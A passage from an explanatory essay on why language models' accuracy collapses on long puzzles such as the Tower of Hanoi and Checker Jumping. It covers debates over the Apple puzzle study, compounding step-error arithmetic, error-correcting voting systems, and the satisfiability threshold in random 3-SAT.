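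The piecemeal runs are good evidence that neither the budget nor voluntary stopping was the main cause of failure at eight disks, since no single answer had to be long. They are weaker evidence about what the cause was. The team attributes the failures to the puzzle's structural complexity, but a solution still took 255 moves and one mistake in any piece ended the attempt, so the risk of a small error could accumulate just as it does in a single long answer. The samples are also small, and a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence).

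Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so an unlucky choice could spoil a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely token. It collapsed earlier, at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi and at four blocks instead of 30 in Blocks World, so random sampling does not seem to cause the cliffs. However, the collapse at four blocks may amount to a single wrong answer, because there is only one puzzle for each number of blocks and a model gives nearly the same answer every time at temperature zero.

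### Should the model have tools?

Khan and colleagues accept that the models Apple tested could not carry out long solutions, but blame this on an interface that gave them no way to run code. They call the difference that tools make an "agentic gap". Their evidence is a handful of ChatGPT conversations about River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini failed every nontrivial case, including five pairs with a boat for three. With access to Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved that case and three smaller ones. Both usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that finds every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

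The two models did differ on 20 pairs with a boat for four. There are about two trillion ways to place 20 pairs and a boat on the two banks, which is too many for a simple search. GPT-4o fell back on a plausible but faulty rule and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty method, but it ran a simulation that exposed the error. It then switched to moving people in pairs and solved the puzzle.

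Even here, the difficulty depends on how the program describes the puzzle. Efimova proves that the program only needs to track the number of actors and the number of agents on each bank, because any solution found this way can be converted into one with named individuals. This leaves only 6n + 2 safe positions for n pairs, or 122 for 20 pairs, so a simple search would have been easy.

The most useful comparison is at five pairs, where o4-mini failed without Python and succeeded with it. The effect is large, but a few conversations are not enough to establish how reliable it is. The 20-pair result is less informative because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with the same size of boat by writing out the crossings.

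Lawrence Chan argues for allowing tools in the Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* because people rarely use a language model without them. Even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access, so Chan asks why a debate about general AI should consider only the language model. Chan also says the Apple paper follows a long series of studies reporting limits of language models, many of which turned out to matter less in practice, and advises readers not to change their minds very much because of another one.

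The argument against allowing tools is that they change what the test measures. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can follow exact rules through a long series of steps. If the model writes a ten-line program and uses Python to generate the moves, the test measures its programming ability instead. For the Tower of Hanoi, it may measure only whether the model remembers a textbook solution.

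Both sides are right about different claims. A sharp drop in performance without tools is poor evidence about what someone could do with the model and a computer. It is better evidence about tasks whose steps a short program can't carry out, such as a long negotiation, where the model has to keep track of the situation itself. Khan and colleagues sensibly propose that evaluators run every test twice, once in text alone and once with a code interpreter and a lasting memory for notes. The gap between the two performance curves then shows how much of the failure comes from having to carry out the steps without tools.

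### What is left of the four cliffs

River Crossing scores for six or more pairs are not evidence of a capability limit, because those puzzles have no solution. The failure at three pairs is genuine for the models Apple tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fail there, so it is not a general limit of reasoning models. The objection to the wording of Blocks World is fair, but nobody has measured the wording's effect well enough to say whether it changed the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed. At least for DeepSeek-R1, the decline on Blocks World was gradual.

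The Checker Jumping result withstands the criticisms best, although critics paid it little attention. Every size of the puzzle has a solution, the models collapsed at 24 moves, or roughly 240 tokens, and asking for the minimum number of moves didn't change the task. Only the argument about tools applies. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the more famous Tower of Hanoi result that the models of early 2025 had trouble with the puzzles themselves.

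In the Tower of Hanoi, the limit on output length can explain failures from about 12 disks upwards, but not the collapse at seven to nine. The model choosing to stop early doesn't explain that collapse well either, because asking for the moves in pieces did not help. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves avoids the collapse, but doesn't show that the model could make the moves itself. None of these checks rules out a model that follows the right method but has a small chance of error at each of the 255 moves needed for eight disks.

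## Calculating the cliff that small step errors produce

If a model follows the right method but occasionally makes a mistake, an evaluator can use simple arithmetic to predict where its accuracy should collapse and how suddenly. The evaluator can then compare the measured curve with that prediction before looking for another cause.

### From one step to a whole solution

Suppose a solution takes T steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, given that all the earlier steps were right, so its step error rate is 1 − p. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p², and the chance of completing the solution is p^T. This formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that the model never recovers from a mistake.

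The 50% horizon is the number of steps T at which p^T = 0.5, so T = ln 0.5 / ln p. This is about 69 steps for p = 0.99, 693 for p = 0.999 and 6,931 for p = 0.9999. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the step error rate, 1 − p. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can hide this progress, since an improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a one-step question.

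In the Tower of Hanoi, T is 2^N − 1, so the success rate falls quickly as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.999 | Success at p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | about 0% | about 0% | 19% |

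A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right solves most eight-disk puzzles and almost no twelve-disk ones, although no move is harder than any other. The position of a Hanoi cliff is a poor measure of progress because cutting the step error rate tenfold moves the curve by only about 3.3 disks. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 2^3.3 is about 10.

### The steepness test

The formula also limits how sudden the fall can be. Success drops to 90% after about 0.105/(1 − p) steps and to 10% after about 2.303/(1 − p) steps. The second number is 21.9 times the first, whatever p is. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, and 2^4.5 is roughly 22, so a constant step error rate spreads the fall from 90% to 10% over about 4.5 disks, and a steeper fall needs another cause.

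You can apply this test quickly without knowing p, because adding one disk roughly doubles T and so roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size should solve about 81% at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in the Apple study seems to fall too steeply for a constant step error rate. It was nearly perfect at five disks and had collapsed by eight. Even a perfect score on 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 89%. From that lower figure, a constant rate would give about 37% at eight disks, or nine successes in 25. DeepSeek-R1's last drop is consistent with a constant rate. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, and squaring that gives about 3% at nine, or less than one success in 25. The bottom of the curve always looks abrupt, so the test is most informative at sizes where the model still usually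 succeeds.

How gradual the predicted fall is depends on how fast the number of moves grows with the size of the puzzle. In Checker Jumping, it grows roughly with the square of the number of checkers, so the fall should be far more gradual. A model that solved 90% of puzzles with four checkers of each colour should not drop to 10% until there are about 22 of each colour.

Differences between attempts can't explain a steep fall either. A model might be more reliable in some attempts than in others, perhaps because it chose a clearer notation. The unreliable attempts fail on fairly small puzzles while the reliable ones succeed on larger ones, so average accuracy falls more gradually. The curve gets steeper only if the step error rate rises as the puzzle grows or something cuts answers off at a certain length. For example, if a model gives up on any solution longer than 200 moves, its accuracy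 would drop to zero between seven and eight disks, however reliable its individual moves were.

The test adds a numerical threshold to Utsho and colleagues' proposal that abrupt collapses reveal pattern matching. A collapse that spans fewer than 4.5 disks is evidence against a constant error rate per step, but a model that follows the right algorithm and becomes less reliable in long answers would produce the same curve.

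### All-or-nothing scoring

In most of these tests, a single wrong move fails the whole answer. The same kind of scoring was central to an earlier debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that in addition problems, for example, larger models got more of the digits right. A metric that accepts only a perfect answer hides this improvement until nearly every digit is right. If an answer has 20 tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 90% raises the success rate from 1% to only 12%. At 99% accuracy, the success rate is 82%.

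Later studies found jumps that this argument does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. It measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only after the model's error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed with web text. That experiment also found sharp transitions on a continuous measure. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues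 had themselves allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

The survey also reports a more basic objection from Krakauer and colleagues. They argue that an accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot by itself show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers have to identify a mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour.

The debate about emergence is about how performance on a fixed task changes as p improves from one model to the next, whereas a puzzle cliff appears as T grows for a single model. All-or-nothing scoring explains why accuracy then falls exponentially with the number of moves, but it can't explain a fall that takes fewer than 4.5 disks. The number of correct moves before the first error is a useful softer measure, and in the Apple study it was sometimes lower with twelve disks than with ten.

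### Evidence that the step error rate rises

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation N times: shifting every letter of a string to the next in the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, or multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no access to tools.

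None of the 19 curves fit a constant error rate per step. Accuracy always fell faster than exponentially, and it typically collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, well within the models' context limits. Hou and colleagues describe the success rate on a task of N steps as exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where β₀ is the error rate for a very short task and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, so the error rate doubled every 231 added steps at the lowest value and every seven at the highest.

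This is strong evidence that the error rate rises with length, but weaker evidence about how it rises, because three other formulas fitted about as well. The researchers do not commit to a mechanism. Their formula makes the error rate depend on the length of the whole task, so it does not distinguish a model that gets worse towards the end from one that is less reliable throughout. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so the models wrote much more than N suggests.

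*A model of errors in transformers* also found that the assumption of independent errors at a constant rate fit its data poorly. It proposes that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The model outputs a wrong token once the total inaccuracy passes a threshold. Because a task repeats the same few kinds of token, the inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, so their total grows faster than it would if they were independent.

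The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, which is roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula for accuracy simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. If c is the number of moves in a Hanoi solution, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over about 2.2 disks, half as many as with a constant error rate per step. Accumulating errors can therefore produce a steep cliff without any sudden loss of reasoning ability.

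The formula matched most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A version in which the inaccuracies are independent fitted about as well, though its larger values of q are harder to interpret. A good fit is therefore not strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

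Sinha and colleagues tested whether models become less reliable after making mistakes, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on one word per turn, without written working.

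All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these tasks. They had more trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy further.

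Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models handled long tasks better. Those with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, but mistakes in the history still lowered it.

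Strict scoring limits how much of a puzzle cliff self-conditioning can explain. If the first mistake already fails the answer, later mistakes cannot lower the score. The step error rate is the chance of a mistake when all earlier steps were right, so the evidence that it rises comes from the experiment with a correct history. Self-conditioning can still matter when a mistake does not immediately fail the answer. For example, a reasoning model may make errors in its working that affect its final answer, and in the Tower of Hanoi a legal move in the wrong direction can be undone.

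With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Another is that the system deleted the working from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. A model that writes a whole Hanoi solution in one response still has all its earlier working in context, and the experiment doesn't show whether thinking would prevent self-conditioning in that case.

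Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without written working, even the large non-reasoning models could not add more than six words at once. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their step error rates were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. These rates don't apply directly to Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, but in Hanoi it has to make each move from the position left by the last one.

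### Errors at temperature zero

The formula p^T can apply even when a model doesn't choose its moves at random. A model that always picks the most likely token can still misread some positions, and p then depends on how often it does so across many positions. The temperature-zero test by Shojaee and colleagues is good evidence against random sampling as the main cause of the cliffs, but not against accumulating errors. Sinha and colleagues found the same decline at temperature zero in the running-total task.

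The temperature test also provides little evidence about steepness. With one Hanoi instance per size and nearly identical answers each time, measured accuracy must be close to either 0% or 100%, so any fall will look like a cliff. DeepSeek-R1's collapse one disk earlier in this test is unsurprising, since with normal sampling it already failed more than 80% of its attempts at eight disks. To draw a meaningful curve at temperature zero, an evaluator needs many different instances of each size, for example with varied starting positions.

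### How MAKER completed a million moves

The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would solve it about once in 10^456 attempts. To avoid this problem, Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that corrects errors at every move before they can affect the next one.

They first measured step error rates on a random sample of moves from several models, then chose OpenAI's small, non-reasoning gpt-4.1-mini because it would be the cheapest reliable option among the commercial models. The full run repeated the same procedure for each move:

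1. The software sends the model the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next move.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. The software collects more responses until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Two responses count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.
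5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move, without any of the earlier working.

The effect of the voting is easy to calculate if each vote goes either to the right answer, with probability p, or to a single wrong one. Swapping every vote in a series that ends with the right answer k votes ahead produces a series that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original series has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Every series that the right answer wins can be paired in this way with one that the wrong answer wins, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

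With p = 0.999 and a lead of three, the odds in favor of the correct choice are about 997 million to 1 at each move, and the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 99.9%. With a lead of two, that chance falls to about 35%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Even with a 10% step error rate, a lead of eight would be enough for a 95% chance of success.

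These figures assume that errors are independent, so a model that gets a move wrong once will probably get it right the next time. In a trial, gpt-4.1-mini attempted 10,000 sampled moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. Repeated errors did appear in the full run, and discarding suspicious responses made them less common. The error rate rose from around 0.1% for shorter responses to about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

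Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. Some responses mistook the first number in a peg's list for the top disk, when it was the bottom one, and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These wrong responses agreed on the move but disagreed about the resulting position, which split their votes.

The measured step error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. This suggests that error rates in single responses rise because the text grows, not because the puzzle is larger. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models in Apple's study had different prompts and had to write out the whole solution.

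MAKER's prompt left the model very little to work out. It gave a strategy that alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve that disk, so the model could choose each move by checking the previous one and comparing the top disks. People had also decided how to divide the task, and ordinary software kept track of the position.

The run therefore shows that gpt-4.1-mini can apply a given rule reliably enough for voting to remove its errors. It does not test whether the model could find the strategy, divide up an unfamiliar problem or keep its place without help. Finding the strategy is probably not a serious obstacle in Hanoi, since models often suggest the same one when the prompt doesn't include it. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the models divide up multiplication problems themselves. With enough votes,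 the models solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Voting does not always help this much. In the running-total task, it improved a non-reasoning Gemma3 model only slightly. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and without written working these models usually failed when they had to add just two words in a turn.

### When isolating steps goes too far

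In Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found a few difficult positions that make accuracy fall much faster than it would with a constant error rate per step, even when the model makes only one move per call and voting is used. o4-mini's success rate dropped from 76% with eleven checkers of each colour (143 moves) to 16% with twelve (168 moves). A constant error rate would give about 72% with twelve.

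GPT-5.2's accuracy does not fall steadily as the puzzles get larger. With one-move calls and voting, it solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. An evaluator who stopped at 15 would have reported a cliff and missed the recovery at 16. Consistent errors at particular positions can explain that recovery, but a general loss of reliability on longer tasks cannot.

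When the models made errors, they had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly. In the hardest positions, o4-mini tended to leave one checker out of a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test it. If they are right, part of this cliff comes from the notation.

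Testing each move in isolation also removes context that can help the model. In the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest position right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. On larger puzzles, it also did better when it could choose how many moves to write in each response than when it had to write one at a time.

LEAD restores some of this context by looking ahead. Without combining the predictions from neighbouring positions, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour fell from 76% to zero. But LEAD used about 7 million tokens for a 195-move solution at that size, compared with 1.5 million for one-move calls with voting and 460,000 for one-move calls alone.

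## Why random constraint problems turn hard at a critical density

Small errors can produce a cliff even when large puzzles need no better method than small ones. In other families of puzzles, the instances themselves change around a certain value of the difficulty parameter. Nearly all of them have a solution below that value and nearly none have one above it, and conventional solvers usually need the most computation near it. The standard example is random 3-SAT, which computer scientists and physicists have studied since the early 1990s.

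### A small formula

3-SAT is a constraint satisfaction problem, so the solver has to give values to variables in a way that makes every condition on a list hold. Each variable is either true or false. Each condition, or clause, offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and it holds if at least one of them is correct. Take these five clauses on three variables:

1. x or y or z
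2. x or y or not z
3. x or not y or z
4. not x or y or z
5. not x or not y or z

A clause fails only when all three of its options are wrong, so each clause here rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments. Clause 1 rules out the assignment in which all three variables are false, and clause 5 rules out the one in which x and y are true and z is false. Three assignments remain, all with z true and at least one of x and y true, so the formula is satisfiable, meaning it has a solution. Three more clauses could rule out the remaining assignments and leave the formula with no solution.

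Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, no matter how many variables the formula has. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) points out that every formula with seven clauses or fewer therefore has a solution. Large formulas can usually have far more than eight clauses and still be satisfiable, because different clauses often rule out the same assignments.

Difficulty depends heavily on the number of options per clause. Cook and Mitchell (1997) note that 2-SAT, with two options per clause, takes only linear time, while 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Until recently, many researchers assumed that the worst-case time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted this assumption in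 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. The new algorithms make no difference to any puzzle that an evaluator could write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improves Anthropic's version but estimates that it still overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. For an evaluator, a "hard" formula is one that takes practical solvers a long time.

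### Clause density and the satisfiability threshold

An ensemble is a rule for drawing random instances of a problem with fixed parameters. For random 3-SAT, the evaluator fixes the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. For each clause, the generator picks three different variables at random and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether the clause contains the variable or its negation. The clause density α is m/n, so a formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses has a density of 3.

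Adding clauses can only remove solutions, so the share of satisfiable formulas falls as α rises. In very large formulas, nearly all of this drop happens near one density, the satisfiability threshold, which is about 4.267 for 3-SAT.

If a solver has a constant error rate per step, its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over a 22-fold range of solution lengths, whatever that rate is. By contrast, Vorobyev (2026) explains in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that the densities at which 90% and 10% of random 3-SAT formulas are satisfiable become arbitrarily close as the number of variables grows.

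### An upper bound from counting solutions

A short calculation shows that the threshold can't be above 5.191. Each of the 2^n possible assignments satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. The expected number of solutions is therefore 2^n (7/8)^m = [2(7/8)^α]^n.

The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed this expected number, because every satisfiable formula has at least one solution. The expected number shrinks exponentially as n grows if 2(7/8)^α is less than 1, which happens when α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.191. At a density of 5.5, for example, the share of satisfiable formulas is at most 66% with 10 variables, 1.6% with 100 and about 10^−18 with 1,000.

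The true threshold is lower than the average number of solutions suggests, because a tiny share of formulas have so many solutions that they dominate the average. At a density of 4.5, formulas with 1,000 variables have about 10^40 solutions on average, yet almost all of these formulas have none.

Solutions come in large groups because many of the variables in a solution can change without breaking a clause. We can estimate how many by fixing an assignment and drawing αn random clauses that it satisfies. Changing a variable breaks a clause only if that variable provides the clause's sole correct option. A satisfied clause has seven equally likely patterns of correct and incorrect options, three of which have just one correct option. Each variable is therefore the sole correct option in 3α/7 clauses on average, and the chance that it is the sole correct option in none is about e^(−3α/7). At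 the threshold this chance is 16%, so in a formula with 1,000 variables, about 160 could be changed individually without breaking a clause.

Mathematicians have lowered the bound by counting fewer solutions. *On the Satisfiability Threshold and Clustering of Solutions of Random 3-SAT Formulas* (Maneva and Sinclair, 2007) describes the general method, which is to count only solutions of a special kind, chosen so that every satisfiable formula has at least one. For instance, we can count only the solutions in which switching any single false variable to true would violate a clause. Every satisfiable formula has such a solution, because we can start from any solution and keep switching variables from false to true until no more can be switched without violating a clause. The expected number is then roughly [(7/8)^α (2 − e^(−3α/7))]^n, which vanishes above a density of about 4.67. More elaborate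 versions brought the bound down to 4.506, and then to 4.4898 in Díaz, Kirousis and Mitsche's *A new upper bound for 3-SAT* (2008).

### Proofs and physics calculations

The more precise figure of 4.267 came from statistical physics. Physicists treat the variables as particles with two states and the number of violated clauses as the energy, so a satisfiable formula is a system that can reach zero energy. Their cavity method calculates what happens when one more variable joins a very large system, assuming the clauses around it branch out like a random tree. Near the threshold, the solutions fall into separate clusters, and the method predicts the density at which the last clusters disappear. This prediction relies on assumptions that physicists did not prove.

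The same method gives a threshold for clauses with any number of options k. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, calculate the predicted values with guaranteed error limits. The simple counting bound gets relatively closer to the prediction as k grows:

| Options per clause (k) | Counting bound | Physics prediction |
|---|---|---|
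| 3 | 5.191 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.740 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.832 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 44.014 | about 43.37 |
| 7 | 88.376 | 87.785 |

Proving that a single threshold exists for every k took over thirty years. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, traces the conjecture to Chvátal and Reed, who also proved that the threshold for 2-SAT is exactly 1. Friedgut later proved that the drop becomes arbitrarily narrow for every k, but not that its location stops moving as n grows. Ding, Sly and Sun (2022), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that the location settles for all sufficiently large k, at the value the physicists predicted. Their proof does not cover k = 3. Gaia Carenini proved in 2026 that a fixed threshold exists for every k of at least 3, and OpenAI soon gave another proof.

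The exact value for 3-SAT is still partly a prediction. Vorobyev gave a computer-checked proof of an upper bound of 4.268, then lowered it with Achlioptas to 4.26678429403, which agrees with the physics value to nine decimal places. But the lower bound that Vorobyev cites, obtained by analysing algorithms that find solutions, is only 3.52. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, lists exact agreement with the physics prediction for every k as an open problem.

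Panchenko also proves that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment almost always violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

### How the drop steepens with size

In small formulas, the drop is gradual. Finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics, describes how the drop sharpens as n grows. *Critical Behavior in the Satisfiability of Random Boolean Expressions* (Kirkpatrick and Selman, 1994) applied this method to random formulas by replacing the density α with y = n^(1/ν) (α − α_c)/α_c, where α_c is the threshold and ν is fitted to the data. If the method works, the curves for different values of n coincide when plotted against y, and the width of the drop shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). For 3-SAT, the experiments suggested that ν is about 1.5. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues reported similar behaviour for every k from 2 to 6.

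However, an exponent fitted to small formulas can be wrong for large ones. *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* describes the empirical work on this as "misleading". If a variable never appears with the opposite sign, a solver can give it the value that satisfies all its clauses and then ignore them. Near the threshold, about 0.5% of clauses can be ignored for this reason, and their number varies randomly from formula to formula by an amount proportional to √n. Two formulas with the same density can therefore differ by that much in the number of clauses that matter, so the width of the drop can't shrink faster than n^(−1/2), as it would with ν = 1.5. Because so few clauses are involved, the effect is easy to miss in small experiments.

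There are also proofs that the drop can't narrow too slowly. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, proved that it spans at most about n/log n clauses. The OpenAI proof that Gamarnik explains gives a much stronger limit. For 3-SAT, the number of clauses at which a growing formula loses its last solution varies by at most about n^(5/6), which corresponds to a width in density of n^(−1/6). The table compares these rates, taking the width at 50 variables as 100%:

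| Variables | Early fit, n^(−2/3) | Fastest possible rate, n^(−1/2) | Slowest rate the proof allows, n^(−1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 25% | 35% | 71% |
| 3,200 | 6% | 13% | 50% |
| 25,600 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 35% |

These rates describe large formulas, and the early fit may still be reasonably accurate at the sizes used in the original experiments. Under the two faster rates, the drop is about four to seven times as wide with 20 variables as with 400. An evaluator who uses formulas short enough for a prompt should therefore expect a gradual drop around the threshold, and should measure it with a conventional solver instead of assuming a sudden change at 4.267.

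### Why solver work peaks

Both the share of satisfiable formulas and the work of solving them change sharply near the threshold, so they are easy to confuse. But the share depends only on the ensemble, while the work also depends on the solver, and they affect test scores differently. Suppose a model has only to decide whether each formula has a solution. If it always answered "yes", it would be right almost every time well below the threshold and wrong almost every time well above it. Its accuracy would show a cliff even though it had done no reasoning, because the share of satisfiable formulas falls there, regardless of how much work they take to solve.

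Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor's *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991) argued that typical instances of many NP-complete problems are easy, and that the hard ones occur at a critical value of some "order parameter". In random 3-SAT this parameter is the clause density. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque's *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992) found that a standard solver worked hardest near the density at which half the formulas were satisfiable. Gent and Walsh (1994) saw the same easy-hard-easy pattern in the median work of two solvers that chose variables differently.

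These were backtracking solvers, which give one variable a value, work out which other values this forces, and continue until they reach a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, they return to their last free choice and try the other value. The choices form a tree, and each extra free choice before a contradiction can double the number of branches.

A rough calculation shows how the density α affects the size of the tree. Suppose the solver has set a fraction θ of the variables at random. For each unset variable, there are now (3/2)αθ(1 − θ) clauses with one wrong option and two undecided ones. If the next choice makes one of the undecided options wrong, the solver has to make the other one right. Each choice therefore forces that many further values on average, and each of those may force more. The chain usually dies out if this number is below 1, but above 1 it can spread until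 it requires some variable to be both true and false. For the same reason, the threshold for 2-SAT is 1.

Since θ(1 − θ) is at most 1/4, the number stays below 1 throughout the search if α is below 8/3, so the solver meets few contradictions and usually finds a solution with little backtracking. At a density of 4.267, the number reaches 1 after the solver has set about 19% of the variables, and at a density of 10 after about 7%. With 200 variables, that is about 39 and 14 variables, respectively. Some of these values are forced rather than chosen, but the difference still has an exponential effect on the size of the tree. The solver reaches contradictions later near the threshold than well above it, where an early contradiction can eliminate huge numbers of assignments at once. Near the threshold, it is also unlikely to find a solution by luck, because there are few or none.

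Between 8/3 and 4.267, solutions almost always exist, but this simple solver can already have difficulty finding them. Better algorithms work at densities closer to 4.267, but each has its own algorithmic threshold, above which it stops finding solutions to large instances.

Problems above the peak are easy only compared with those near it. Gent and Walsh cite a proof that all algorithms based on resolution, including basic backtracking solvers, need exponential time on almost all large random formulas with a density above 5.6. Formulas with a density of 10 are easier than formulas near the threshold with the same number of variables, but they also become hard as the number of variables grows.

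Averages can also hide a few very hard instances. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions away from the peak where formulas were usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. An evaluator who draws ten formulas from such a region may miss the hard ones entirely, or may draw one and mistake it for a trend.

A sharp drop in satisfiability does not by itself make a problem hard, since 2-SAT has a sharp threshold but can be solved in linear time. In *Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) studied what separates easy problems from hard ones by mixing clauses with two and three options. They linked the growth in solver time to the share of variables that have the same value in every assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Solver time grew only polynomially with n when this share rose smoothly from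 zero at the threshold, but exponentially when it jumped. This makes sense for a backtracking solver, because setting one such variable wrongly early in the search makes everything below it in the tree useless. But the jump cannot fully explain hardness, because random systems of linear equations with true-or-false unknowns have a similar jump, and a computer can solve them quickly by eliminating one unknown at a time.

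### Which puzzles can have this kind of transition?

The Tower of Hanoi can't have this kind of phase transition. It has one instance for each number of disks, and that instance is always solvable, so there is no ensemble whose solvable share could fall. Varying the starting position, as BeyondBench does, creates an ensemble, but all of its instances are solvable too. Adding disks also doesn't raise any density of constraints. The performance cliff on Hanoi therefore needs another explanation, such as the longer solution. The same is true of Checker Jumping and of the Blocks World puzzles in the Apple study.

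River Crossing with a three-seat boat becomes unsolvable at six pairs, but there is only one puzzle for each combination of pairs and seats. A larger sample would therefore not change the switch from solvable to unsolvable, and that switch does not get sharper as the puzzle grows.

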